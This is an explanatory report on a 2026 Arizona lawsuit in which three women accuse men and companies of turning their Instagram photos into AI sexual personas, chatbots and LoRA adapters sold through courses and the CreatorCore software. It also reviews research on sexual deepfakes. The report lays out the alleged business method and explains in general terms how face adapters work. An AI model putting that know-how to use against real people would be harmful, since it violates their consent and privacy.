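# The Arizona lawsuit over AI-generated pornography made from women's Instagram photos

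## The lawsuit, the parties and the basic terms

On 22 January 2026, three women sued three men, four businesses and up to fifty unnamed defendants in the Superior Court of Arizona in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The women accuse the defendants of copying their Instagram photos, using generative AI to turn the photos into sexualized images, videos and chatbots, and selling others the method and software to do the same. The women are seeking money in a civil case, so a verdict in their favour would not convict anyone of a crime.

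Their lawyers, Perez Hesano, Brand and colleagues (2026), set out the women's account in *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, which has 443 numbered paragraphs over 143 pages. According to the complaint, two of the men spent more than three years collecting pictures of women from social media, making AI copies that viewers could not tell from the originals, and earning money from the resulting traffic and from paid sexual content. The women had posted ordinary pictures of their daily lives. They say they never consented to any of this and learned of it only in July 2025, when people who knew them recognized them in viral posts. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona lawsuit filed against AI platforms over nonconsensual explicit deepfakes*, one of them described the results as nearly exact likenesses of her in "pictures I've never seen before".

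The women say they lost control over who sees them nude and what they appear to be doing, and that they may never learn how far the images have spread. They say the defendants used their likenesses to advertise the products that made the images. They fear for their physical safety because customers who paid to chat with what they took for a real woman may believe they have a relationship with her, and one of them might find her. The women also claim lost income and serious emotional distress.

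### The plaintiffs

The court papers identify the women by initials. American courts normally expect people to sue under their own names, so the lawyers asked for permission to use initials, citing the sexual nature of the case and the risk of further harm. If the public file gave full names, anyone who had seen the images could put a name to them. The lawyers also blacked out the faces of other women whose pictures appear among the exhibits, even in the sealed version of the complaint, which the public cannot read.

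According to the complaint, two of the three plaintiffs live in Maricopa County, and the third lived outside Arizona when the lawyers filed. The lawyers add that the events began while she was an Arizona resident, but they say so "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they have reason to think true but cannot yet vouch for. Her residence could matter because the lawyers rely on harm suffered in Arizona to argue that an Arizona court may judge companies from other states. News outlets have mostly described the plaintiffs as Arizonans. Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* refers to "three Arizona women", and The Independent's *Arizona women sue AI startup coach for allegedly using their social media* places all three in the state. The headline of ABC15 Arizona's *Lawsuit* uses "Valley women", after the local name for greater Phoenix.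 Another edition of the Axios story, *Women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026), leaves the state out of its headline, which is safer.

### The defendants

The table gives each defendant's alleged role. No entry in its last column is a court's finding.

| Defendant | Who or what it is | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Beau Schultz | Maricopa County resident; CreatorCore's agent for receiving legal papers | Co-founder of the business; made and sold AI copies of the women |
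| Jackson Webb | Maricopa County resident | Co-founder, with the same alleged conduct |
| Lucas Webb | Maricopa County resident | User and paid promoter of the software; spoke for the business in subscriber chats |
| AI ModelForge | An informal association, not a registered company | Name under which the men sold courses, called "Blueprints", on making money from AI characters |
| CreatorCore, LLC | Arizona company | Subscription software that generated the characters and their images |
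| Features & Labels, Inc., known as fal | Delaware corporation based in California | Model host: ran the AI models on which CreatorCore depended |
| Phyziro, LLC | Texas company | Payment processor: handled CreatorCore's card payments |
| John Does 1–50 | People and firms not yet identified | Promoters, a developer, makers of AI models, subscribers |

Much of the complaint concerns "the ModelForge Defendants", which covers Schultz, both Webbs, one unnamed promoter, AI ModelForge and CreatorCore. Because of this grouping, it is often unclear which man allegedly did what. The allegations specific to Lucas Webb are narrower than those against Schultz and Jackson Webb. He allegedly used CreatorCore to make and sell AI copies of the plaintiffs, and earned commissions by steering followers from his own accounts to the business. The lawyers credit the software to Schultz, Jackson Webb and an unidentified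 developer, so when Axios reported that, according to the lawsuit, three of the men created the company, it may not have meant the three named men.

Press accounts also blur the companies' roles. The Independent wrote of four companies that the lawsuit claims are associated with the men. That description fits AI ModelForge and CreatorCore, but the women sue fal and Phyziro as outside suppliers that allegedly provided something the business needed and ignored how the business used it. ABC15 Arizona distinguished the suppliers from the core group but called them "third-party defendants", a term lawyers reserve for someone an existing defendant brings into a case. The women sued both suppliers directly.

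"John Doe" is a placeholder for a defendant whose identity the plaintiff does not know. The first three Does are two alleged promoters and the developer. Two more are the makers of two AI models available through fal. When they filed, the lawyers could not tell whether the models' names referred to outside developers or were only fal's labels. The remaining Does cover subscribers and account holders who allegedly used the women's pictures, and any other AI models involved. Identifying them may take time. Sean Harrington, who directs a legal technology studio at Arizona State University's law school, told Axios that online anonymity makes the people who create and distribute such material exceedingly hard to find.

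### Seventeen counts

A count is a separate legal claim with its own list of defendants, and a court can reject one count and let another proceed. The complaint has seventeen counts, which fall into two groups.

- Nine counts concern the conduct of the people accused of running and promoting the business. They range from carelessness and the breach of two criminal statutes to defamation and the commercial use of the women's likenesses.
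- Eight counts concern the tools and services. Four treat the courses and the CreatorCore software as badly designed or dangerous products, three target fal (one of them together with the unidentified model makers), and one targets Phyziro.

Schultz and Jackson Webb are also defendants in the four counts over the courses and the software, as the alleged designers. The two businesses are also defendants in seven of the nine counts about conduct.

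Only one of the seventeen counts is based on Arizona's revenge porn law, Section 13-1425 of the state's criminal code, and neither fal nor Phyziro is a defendant in that count. If a judge dismissed it, the other sixteen would remain. Axios reported that the women sued under the revenge porn law, a common description of the case that is too narrow.

### What a complaint is, and what the women must prove

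A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs give their account of what happened and state which laws they believe the defendants broke. The defendants may then admit the allegations, deny them or ask the judge to dismiss the claims. Axios reported in March 2026 that the defendants in this case had not yet responded.

The complaint's claims remain allegations until a defendant admits them or a court rules on them, and the evidence for them varies. Some paragraphs include screenshots of the defendants' alleged advertisements and chats, while others rely on inference. For example, CreatorCore allegedly advertised that its users generated more than 1,000 new AI characters a week, and the lawyers count each character as a real woman whose identity someone took. The advertised figure cannot establish that, because some characters might be invented and others might depict the same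 woman.

The women carry the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil claim, a plaintiff has to show that the allegation is more likely true than not, which lawyers call "a preponderance of the evidence". Some civil claims require "clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard but still far easier to meet than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed in a criminal trial. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, a statute on which the women do not rely, uses both civil standards. A plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence to win damages under it, but only a preponderance to win a permanent declaration, a formal ruling on the parties' rights.

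The difference between the civil and criminal standards matters here because two of the seventeen counts are based on criminal statutes. The women can try to prove that the defendants broke those statutes without waiting for a prosecutor to charge anyone. If they succeed, they would receive damages, but no defendant would get a criminal record.

### "Tier 3" and the money at stake

The complaint is marked "Tier 3" under its title. Arizona courts sort civil cases into three tiers to decide how much discovery each side may take. During discovery, the parties demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. Bivens (2017), in *Petition to Amend the Arizona Rules of Civil Procedure*, proposed changes to the discovery rules on behalf of a court reform committee that wanted civil cases to cost less and end sooner. The tiers took effect on 1 July 2018.

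Under *Rule 26.2. Tiered Limits to Discovery Based on Attributes of Cases*, a case starts in Tier 3 if the plaintiffs together claim $300,000 or more, leaving aside punitive damages, interest, lawyers' fees and costs. A judge may move it later. Complexity counts as well as money, and product liability cases generally belong in the top tier. The difference in scale is large:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
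|---|---|---|
| Damages claimed | $50,000 or less | $300,000 or more |
| Questioning of fact witnesses, per side | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| Written questions, per side | 5 | 20 |
| Requests for documents, per side | 5 | 10 |
| Time to finish | 120 days | 240 days |

All the defendants count as one side, so Schultz and fal would share the same thirty hours, although fal might well want to blame CreatorCore for whatever happened on its servers. A judge can adjust the shares for good cause. True third-party defendants would count as a separate side. ABC15 uses that term loosely, and taking it literally would change how the hours are divided.

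The tier is also the closest indication of how much money is at stake. GilBride, Popolizio and colleagues, writing for an Arizona law firm, noted in 2018 that Arizona's rules can bar a plaintiff from naming a dollar figure in the complaint. The women's lawyers ask only for "a fair and reasonable amount", with interest and costs. In several counts they also claim the revenue the defendants earned from the women's likenesses, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff.

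The plaintiffs do not expressly ask the judge to order anyone to delete the images or shut down the software, though they leave room for "other and further relief". But one of the women told FOX 10 Phoenix that she hoped everything would come down soon, and Cristina Perez Hesano said the lawyers wanted to create law and establish safeguards. Damages might push other companies to adopt safeguards, but would not by themselves remove the images.

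### Sexual deepfake, AI persona, likeness

A **sexual deepfake** is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act that did not happen. Section 13-1425 has a close equivalent, "realistic pictorial representation", which means an image that someone created or modified so that it reasonably appears to be a genuine picture of an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act. The women's lawyers more often write "NSFW", short for "not safe for work", for explicit content of any kind. The alleged advertisements also include clips that are not explicit, in which an AI copy of a plaintiff is clothed but posed suggestively. Such a clip may support a claim over the commercial use of a woman's appearance, but it fits poorly under a statute about nudity and sexual acts.

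An **AI persona** is an online character whose pictures, videos and messages someone produces with AI. People in the trade call this an "AI influencer", but the women's lawyers define that term in the complaint as an indistinguishable copy of a real woman or girl, made without her knowledge. Reporters use the term more loosely. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* describes "AI generated influencers" that appear in fake bedroom pictures with famous men and draw viewers to a site selling nude images. In that article, the celebrities are the real people who haven't consented, and the term applies whether or not the woman in the picture is based on a real one. The lawyers' definition assumes copying, but the plaintiffs have to prove that particular personas were copies of them.

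A person's **likeness** is her recognizable appearance, which the law can protect apart from any one photograph. The women need this idea because an AI image of one of them may reproduce none of the pictures she posted, yet people who know her will still recognize her, even if the room and clothes are invented. None of the seventeen counts is based on copyright, which protects a particular photograph and usually belongs to whoever took it.

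## How the alleged business worked, from copied photographs to paid courses

The women's lawyers describe a business that grew in two phases. For about three years, Schultz and Jackson Webb allegedly ran AI personas themselves and earned money from men who watched the clips, subscribed and paid for pictures. From 2025 they allegedly also sold courses on the method and their software, CreatorCore. This complicates the case, because a sexual deepfake of a plaintiff made after those sales began could have come from the defendants or from any of their customers.

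### The early years

*Complaint and Petition for Damages* alleges that, early in the business, the men opened social media accounts for personas they had copied from women's photographs, posted suggestive clips, and linked the accounts to paid pages with explicit content. The lawyers also allege that the men chose the women partly because they seemed unlikely to find out.

The evidence for these years is thin. The lawyers do not know which AI model the men used before 2025, and they allege only "upon information and belief" that the men used the plaintiffs' likenesses before the courses and CreatorCore existed. The evidence is firmer for one of the women. A sign-up link in the course materials named a persona as the referrer. The lawyers say this persona is an AI copy of her, with an account on the subscription site Fanvue that the defendants set up and ran. If they are right, the account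 existed by the time the defendants used the link in the course, but the link does not show how much earlier they created it.

### How a LoRA adapter keeps one face the same

An image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Its developers train it on a very large collection of images, and the training produces the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model draws. Someone who asks an ordinary model twice for a picture of a dark-haired woman in a café will usually get two different women, because many faces fit the description.

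A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter makes the model generate one particular face. Its maker supplies pictures of a single subject, and a training program calculates how the model's numbers would have to change for the model to reproduce that subject. Changing all the numbers would be slow and would produce a huge file for every subject, so LoRA leaves the original numbers alone and stores a compact correction to them.

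Suppose one part of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a million in all. A full correction would need another million. LoRA instead multiplies two narrow grids, such as one of 1,000 by 10 and another of 10 by 1,000, and adds the result to the original grid. The file then stores only 20,000 numbers, or 2% of the original. It can be this small because the original model already covers faces, light and clothing in general, so the file only has to add what sets one person apart.

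The user can then ask for any scene, changing the room, clothes and pose while the face and figure stay recognizable. This would explain why one of the women told FOX 10 Phoenix about AI versions of herself in places she had never visited. The lawyers also allege that CreatorCore could produce nude images of a woman from clothed photographs alone. To do this, the software has to invent the unclothed body using patterns from other images. The woman interviewed by FOX 10 objects that viewers cannot tell the body is invented.

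According to the complaint, the business depended on each persona looking the same every time. A man who followed a link from an Instagram clip to a paid page expected to find the same woman there. He might buy pictures of her for months, and a changing face would have exposed the business. The lawyers argue that the defendants copied real women because a real person's face is consistent across her photographs.

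That explanation is plausible, but it does not prove that any particular persona was a copy, because someone could also train an adapter on consistent pictures of an invented character. The lawyers mention LoRA adapters only in connection with CreatorCore, and the men may have worked differently before 2025.

### Views, subscriptions, chats and pictures made to order

The public clips allegedly earned money from social media traffic and advertised the paid pages. The men wrote suggestive captions for the clips and linked to the persona's Fanvue page in the account's profile.

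On Fanvue, creators charge a subscription for access to their pictures and videos, many of them sexual. The lawyers compare it to OnlyFans and say the main difference is that Fanvue accepts personas made entirely with AI. Fanvue tells creators that it is "pleased to welcome AI creators". Creators receive 85% of what customers pay for a short introductory period and 80% after that, when a $9.99 subscription earns the seller about $7.99. The lawyers say the men also profited from customers who forgot to cancel.

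New subscribers allegedly received automated chat messages that appeared to come from the woman in the pictures. A chatbot or one of the men then kept up the conversation, flirted with the customer and tried to learn what he wanted to see. With the chatbot, the men could hold many such conversations at once without hiring anyone. In one advertisement, the seller said, "I don't even talk to them the AI girl does".

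Customers could also use the chat to request pictures or videos, which the seller could generate and send locked until the customer paid to open them. Customers could leave tips too. The lawyers allege that some individuals spent thousands of dollars on a persona and a few spent more than $10,000. They also say that men misled by the Fanvue chats believe they have spent thousands of dollars on the plaintiffs individually.

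For the women, the made-to-order pictures may be the worst part of the scheme. A real performer can turn down a request, but with a persona only the seller could refuse, and the seller earned money by agreeing. The lawyers write that "anyone with a fantasy and a credit card" could decide what a woman's likeness would appear to do. They also point to advice in the later courses to send every customer two or three paid items a week. They calculate that this comes to between 100 and 150 explicit pictures or videos of one woman a year, not counting special orders.

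### What the paying customers knew

If the allegations are true, the men also deceived their customers. A subscriber who received affectionate messages in a woman's name might reasonably have thought she was writing them, and might have paid more because of it.

Some of these customers would have learned from Fanvue's labels that the accounts were AI-generated. According to Fanvue's *How do I know if a creator is AI?*, every AI account carries a tag at the bottom of its profile text. The company expects customers to look for the tag before they subscribe and, if it was visible, refuses refunds to anyone who later complains that the creator was AI. Whether a customer knew would therefore depend on whether the account carried the tag and whether he scrolled down to it. Even a customer who read it would have learned only that software made the pictures. He could still have thought the woman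 was invented, although according to the lawyers she was real and had not agreed to any of this.

Fanvue's *Community Guidelines* (2025) forbid what the men allegedly did. They require a clear label on AI media and ban its use to impersonate anyone other than the account owner. Before publishing an AI replica of a real person, the account holder needs that person's documented consent and a check of their identity. This wording dates from 10 September 2025, after much of the alleged conduct, so it does not show which rules applied earlier.

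The rules are also hard to enforce against someone who hides where a face came from. Fanvue verifies AI accounts the same way it verifies human creators, but for a fully AI-generated persona the check establishes only who holds the account. The holder's identity documents would not show that the persona reproduces a real woman. Fanvue is not named as a defendant.

### Selling the method and the tools

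According to the complaint, Schultz and Jackson Webb kept their own personas in 2025 but also began "monetizing the monetization of unsuspecting women and girls by others", and started selling several more things.

The courses allegedly taught buyers how to create a persona, produce explicit material, attract followers and set prices on Fanvue. The men sold them through Whop and Skool, two websites where people offer lessons and run paid groups. The Skool version was a fourteen-day programme whose last lesson was titled "Scaling to $10k a Month". Subscribers to CreatorCore, which was sold separately, received monthly credits to spend on personas, pictures and videos.

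| Product | Alleged price | What the buyer received |
|---|---|---|
| Course on Whop | $24.95 a month, or $69.97 once | Lessons, videos and a paid chat group |
| Course on Skool | $48 a month | Fourteen-day programme |
| CreatorCore, cheapest plan | $29.95 a month | Credits, without explicit content |
| CreatorCore, middle plan | $69.99 a month | Credits, with explicit content |
| CreatorCore, dearest plan | $129.99 a month | Credits, with explicit content |

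The cheapest plan that allowed explicit content cost about $40 a month more than the one that did not, so the sellers were charging specifically for that function. They allegedly refused to remove it even when keeping it meant losing their payment processor, Stripe.

A beginner who took the monthly course on Whop and the middle CreatorCore plan would have paid $94.94 in the first month. After Fanvue took its share, he would have needed twelve subscribers at $9.99 to cover that. If he kept paying for three months and sold nothing, the defendants would still have taken in about $285.

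The defendants stood to earn more from recruits who succeeded, because the course materials allegedly sent subscribers to Fanvue through the defendants' own referral link. According to Fanvue's *Referrals*, a creator who brings in another creator receives 5% of the newcomer's earnings for three years, without reducing the newcomer's income. A recruit who earned the $10,000 a month in the lesson title would have brought the defendants $500 a month, or $18,000 over the three years.

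Buyers who did not want to build a persona could allegedly buy a "Done for You" package, in which the defendants created the persona, gathered followers for its social media accounts, filled its Fanvue page with explicit content and loaded it into the buyer's CreatorCore account. CreatorCore also sold ready-trained LoRA adapters. The lawyers say that an adapter of one plaintiff was on sale when they filed, and they believe that CreatorCore had sold adapters of the other two. Since an adapter is a file, the company could sell copies of it to any number of buyers, and removing one buyer's account would not stop the others from making new pictures of the woman.

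The defendants allegedly supported the business with chat groups on Whop, Discord and Telegram, where they answered technical questions and encouraged subscribers who posted their results. The lawyers count hundreds of explicit images and videos in the groups, some showing the plaintiffs. According to the complaint, Schultz and Jackson Webb never discouraged a subscriber from using a woman's pictures.

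The sellers were allegedly more explicit in their paid course than in public. In an Instagram post quoted by The Independent, they invited people to "build a unique AI persona" from reference photos without saying whose, so a reader could have assumed he would use his own pictures or those of a willing model. According to the lawyers, the course told subscribers to look on Google or Instagram for a girl they "would like to change". People who knew the plaintiffs recognized them in the personas, which would make it harder for the defendants to argue, based on the word "change", that the personas were different people from the women in the photographs.

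Selling the software also meant that more people could copy a woman's photographs. Cristina Perez Hesano told Axios that a private Instagram account doesn't protect a woman, because the person who copies and uploads her pictures is sometimes one of her own contacts.

Other people in the trade had also gone from running personas to teaching. In Marketplace's *AI pimping accounts are exploding on social media*, the journalist Jason Koebler describes an operator who turned an AI persona's account into an advertisement for a class costing about $250. Koebler's publication, 404 Media, reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts and several money-making guides for *Inside the Booming AI Pimping Industry*, which found that off-the-shelf tools had made such accounts "trivially easy" to create and profit from. If so, the defendants were selling convenience and instruction more than rare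 technical skill.

### The women as advertisements and teaching examples

The plaintiffs' likenesses allegedly appeared throughout the second phase. An AI copy of one woman, scantily dressed and sitting at a computer in front of a Fanvue sign, was at the top of several course modules on Whop. Likenesses of the other two were on CreatorCore's homepage. In the subscriber chats, Schultz and Jackson Webb allegedly used copies of the plaintiffs to show what the software could do, including generating nude images, and to help subscribers with technical problems.

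More than fifty social media accounts allegedly advertised the courses and the software using the same group of women. The advertisers mixed clips of the personas with shots of private jets, Lamborghinis and exotic places, and added captions about money. One caption reads "She's not my girlfriend. She's my best paid employee", and another ends with "She's not even real".

In that caption, the sellers allegedly told prospective recruits that they had made the woman up, while in the Fanvue chats they let paying customers believe she was real. By the lawyers' account, both groups were misled, because the persona was a copy of a real person.

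The strongest evidence here may be a training video about making images. The lawyers say that the presenter works with a persona copied from one of the plaintiffs and uses a photograph from her personal Instagram profile alongside it. The defendants could call a resemblance between the persona and the woman a coincidence, but her own photograph on the presenter's screen would be much harder to explain away. The allegations about the second phase are generally better documented than those about the early years, because the sellers had to publish their advertisements and lessons to make money from them.

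### How large was it?

The lawyers write that by 2 August 2025, CreatorCore had more than 8,000 subscribers, who had generated over 500,000 images and videos from more than 20,000 women and girls. If the last figure counts personas, there were on average two or three personas for each subscriber and about 25 images or videos for each persona.

Twenty-five is a small number for a business whose sellers were supposed to send out new material every week. Perhaps many subscribers made a persona or two to try the software and never opened an account for them. If so, the 20,000 would include many personas that nobody sold online, though a single picture can still harm the woman in it.

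The complaint also gives 500,000 as the number of images and videos that CreatorCore's users generate every 30 days. The two uses of the figure would agree if the software had been on sale for only a month by 2 August. In that case, users would have created 20,000 personas in that month, or about 4,700 a week, and the later figure of 1,000 a week would be a sharp fall. But the lawyers say that the numbers have risen substantially since August.

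The other possibility is that use grew after August. The men began developing CreatorCore in 2025, so even if they had started selling it on 1 January, users would have averaged about 70,000 images and videos every 30 days up to August. That figure would have had to rise sevenfold to reach 500,000, while the number of new personas rose by about half, from roughly 650 a week to 1,000. Both increases could be real if users were making many more pictures of each persona. Somebody may also have mistaken a running total for a monthly rate. CreatorCore's or fal's server records should show which explanation is right.

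The lawyers' yearly totals are even weaker. The lawyers hold CreatorCore responsible for taking the likenesses of over 52,000 women and girls and generating over six million images and videos "in a given year". They projected these totals by multiplying 1,000 personas a week by 52 and 500,000 images and videos a month by twelve. But CreatorCore was offline for part of 2025, after it lost Stripe, so it cannot have kept up that pace all year.

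ABC15 Arizona reported the claim that the software had generated millions of images and videos, but did not explain that this figure rests on a projection. At a constant 500,000 every 30 days, the total would have reached about 3.4 million by the day the lawyers filed. "Millions" could therefore be correct, but only if the monthly rate is accurate.

The weekly figure of 1,000 is CreatorCore's own advertising claim, and it counts personas rather than women. The lawyers allege that several subscribers made personas of the same plaintiffs, which suggests that some women were counted more than once. CreatorCore's terms of service also prohibited content showing real people without their consent, although the lawyers say that the defendants never enforced this and taught subscribers to do the opposite. If most subscribers followed the course, most personas probably began with a real woman. The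 number of women could therefore be large but still well below 52,000.

Estimates of how many people took up the business also vary. In one paragraph, the lawyers write that the courses led tens of thousands of people to adopt the method and that they believe thousands bought the courses. The Telegram channel had 19,423 subscribers and the Discord channel 656. The 8,000 CreatorCore subscribers are a better guide to the number of active users, because people can follow a channel without paying for a course or making a sexual deepfake. Even that number might include people who had already cancelled.

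### What the men earned

The most specific claim about income is that one Instagram post drew more than 16 million views in just over a month and brought in over $50,000, or about $3 per thousand views. The lawyers present the sum as income from social media traffic but do not say who paid it.

The $50,000 could have come from Fanvue subscriptions rather than from Instagram. At $7.99 each after Fanvue's share, about 6,300 new subscriptions would have produced that amount, or roughly one for every 2,600 views. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers say that a post with the same number of views advertised the defendants' businesses. If it is the same post, some of the income may have come from selling courses and software. The women claim the revenue that the defendants earned from the women's likenesses, so they will have to show which revenue that was.

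Most of the other sums come from the sellers. In the course materials, they allegedly claimed to have made more than $4 million from AI personas. Spread evenly over three years, that would be about $111,000 a month. If it all came from $9.99 subscriptions, the men would have needed nearly 14,000 paying subscribers at any one time. Sales of expensive pictures in chat would lower that number. It is unclear whether the $4 million means sales or profit, or whether it includes income from teaching.

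The advertisements follow a pattern. The seller says that he built a persona in twenty minutes or so, and then gives a number of men and a price. Four of them allow a simple calculation, assuming that each man paid once and that the sales went through Fanvue:

| Advertised sales | Total paid by customers | Left after Fanvue's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15,789 men at $9.99 | $157,732 | $126,186 |
| 19,322 men at $9.99 | $193,027 | $154,421 |
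| 16,890 men at $11.99 | $202,511 | $162,009 |
| 2,017 men at $11.99, in one month | $24,184 | $19,347 |

The captions give no evidence that these sales took place. Two more advertisements use almost the same sentence, with $470 a day in one and $467 in the other, which looks more like a template than a record of actual earnings. The sellers also had a reason to exaggerate, because they were advertising a way to get rich. The Independent reported that in one of their more modest pitches, they said followers could quit their jobs if they persuaded 400 people to pay $10 a month. After Fanvue's share, that would leave $3,200 a month, before the cost of the software and the course.

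If all 8,000 subscribers were paying at the same time, CreatorCore would have taken in about $240,000 a month if they were all on the cheapest plan and just over $1 million if they were all on the most expensive. It would have had to pay fal for the images and videos its users generated.

None of these amounts is verified income. Fanvue's payout records and the card payments handled by Stripe and Phyziro would be much better evidence, and the women's lawyers can ask for them during discovery. If the $4 million the defendants boasted about is true, it increases the revenue that the women can try to claim. To dispute it, the men might have to admit that they misled the people who bought their courses.

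## What researchers have found about sexual deepfakes and their harms

Many of the complaint's figures come from the sellers' advertising. Independent research can partly check three of the women's broader claims: that sexual deepfakes are easy to make, that the trade in them is large, and that they do serious harm. None of the researchers studied CreatorCore or the named defendants, so their work can make the allegations more or less plausible but cannot prove them.

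### How easy the images are to make

The most detailed evidence comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of image models that people had adapted to reproduce a particular person and then offered for anyone to download. Most were LoRA adapters. The researchers concluded from the makers' descriptions and online tutorials that someone could produce an adapter with as few as 20 pictures and about fifteen minutes of processing on a good home computer.

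An ordinary Instagram account can easily contain 20 pictures of its owner. The researchers' figure of fifteen minutes also makes the twenty minutes in the defendants' alleged advertisements believable. But the researchers took their figure from a tutorial and did not time the process themselves, and it probably leaves out the work of collecting pictures and setting up the software.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that newer tools can make a fake nude or a short sexual video from a single photograph, and that some commercial services charge as little as six cents an image. The 20 pictures are probably a better guide to what the defendants would have needed, because a persona needs a consistent face.

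People who have made sexual deepfakes describe the process as simple. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Australian adults who admitted making or sharing such images, or threatening to. One started with very little knowledge and was "really surprised at how easy it was". Ten people are too few to show what is typical, but their accounts fit the technical evidence.

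All this helps the women explain how the defendants could have done what the lawsuit alleges. It also means someone with no connection to CreatorCore could have made a given picture of a plaintiff, so the women will need evidence linking particular images to the defendants or their customers.

### How large the trade is

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share AI models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also checked 15,349 models by hand on Civitai and a second site, and found 2,083 that imitated real people. Judging by the names, 96% of those people were women.

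These figures measure the supply of tools, not the number of sexual images or the money people make from them. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. The makers tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave them a reason to be discreet. The count also omits adapters that people keep to themselves or sell through a private service, as CreatorCore allegedly did.

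Most, but not all, of the people imitated were famous. Makers had tagged 1,165 of the models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one model imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. The decision covered every model in the Civitai count, and a later note in the university's press release, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), welcomed it. But copies survive elsewhere. Cui and colleagues followed links that users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted in early 2026 and found 1,451 models whose makers described them as sexual. Nearly all were on one archive site. About 63% of the archived models had disappeared at least once from the site that first offered them, but anyone could still download them. If CreatorCore sold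 adapters of the plaintiffs, buyers' copies could be just as hard to remove.

The little evidence about prices suggests they are low. Civitai used to let users offer money for a model or image they wanted. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and the researchers classed only 24 of the 323 as sexually explicit. For explicit requests of every kind, including those for invented characters, users paid $6 on average and about $13,800 in total. The true total is higher because some users paid each other outside the system.

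That is far less than the $4 million the defendants allegedly boasted of earning. But Ghosh and colleagues studied one-off commissions, so the market for AI personas could still be large.

The best independent evidence on the persona business is journalism. In April 2024, 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies* described Instagram accounts that took real women's videos and replaced the faces with AI-generated ones. By November 2024, 404 Media, with support from WIRED, was reporting hundreds of these accounts, many of which led viewers to dating sites or paid pages. Human creators complained that the accounts were reducing their income. A later 404 Media article, *People are using AI to create influencers with Down syndrome*, described an industry with its own tools, advertising strategies and paid courses.

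The accounts in those early reports combined a real woman's body with an invented face, so her friends might not have recognized her. The plaintiffs allege that software added invented nude bodies to their real faces. The reporting supports the claim that people were making a business of women's stolen material before the defendants allegedly began selling courses in 2025, but it documents a different kind of copying. The reporters also looked for suspicious accounts rather than taking a random sample, and a large following does not show how much an account earns.

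The complaint's figure of 500,000 images and videos a month, or about 17,000 a day, is technically possible. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, or roughly 270,000 a day. Grok has a far larger audience, so the comparison doesn't show that the complaint's figure is accurate.

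### How many people appear in sexual deepfakes

Some researchers survey people about whether they have been targets of sexual deepfakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites one such survey in ten countries. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes another, led by RMIT University in Australia. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, instead checked whether deepfake pornography was linked to members of national parliaments in the European Union.

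| Source | People covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 16,000 people in ten countries | Someone generated an intimate image of them without consent | 2.2% |
| RMIT survey reported by Xinhua | Over 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States | Someone made or shared such an image with AI, or threatened to release one | 7% overall; 10.2% of men, 3.8% of women |
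| Shultz | 5,872 sitting members of parliament | The member appeared in deepfake pornography or had a link to it | About 1 in 14 women, 1 in 500 men |

The two surveys differ partly because RMIT's researchers included threats. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which also covers more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, reports that almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some kind of sexual image abuse. Threats were the most common kind and altered images the least common, so including threats can make a big difference to a survey's results. AI tools have also improved since the earlier surveys, so some of the increase may be real. Flynn and colleagues found published estimates for adults ranging from 1.8% to 14.1%.

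The RMIT survey and Shultz's audit seem to contradict each other on whether men or women are affected more. Men in the survey reported the abuse more than twice as often as women, while Shultz found sexual deepfakes of 138 women and nine men in parliament. After adjusting for age, prominence and other differences, Shultz estimated that the women were 33 times as likely as the men to be affected. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that the researchers found the politicians on known deepfake sites, so the audit covers published material. Threats may account for part of the difference, because a blackmailer has to contact the target, while someone who posts a sexual deepfake for strangers has no reason to tell the woman in it.

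Any survey is likely to miss many cases because only victims who know about the deepfakes can report them. By their own account, the three plaintiffs would all have answered no if surveyed as late as June 2025. A survey's result is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of victims who have found out. If only one victim in four knew, a result of 2.2% would correspond to a true rate of 8.8%. Nobody knows the actual share, and asking more people the same question would not reveal it.

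Searching the internet avoids this problem but misses whatever stays in private chats and accounts. It also works much better for well-known people. Cui and colleagues found images of one celebrity in 38 separate 4chan discussions, while images of people who weren't famous rarely left the discussion where they first appeared. A private person's friends would have to come across that one discussion to warn her.

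Even so, over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos on the forum and classed 55.8% as showing people who were not celebrities. They contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research, but the comparison exaggerates the change because some of that research covered a site that allowed only deepfakes of celebrities. The team also used AI to decide who was famous, and it misjudged 12 of 100 test images. If every mistake was a celebrity classed as a non-celebrity, the real share could be as low as 44%, which would still be more than 10,000 images and videos.

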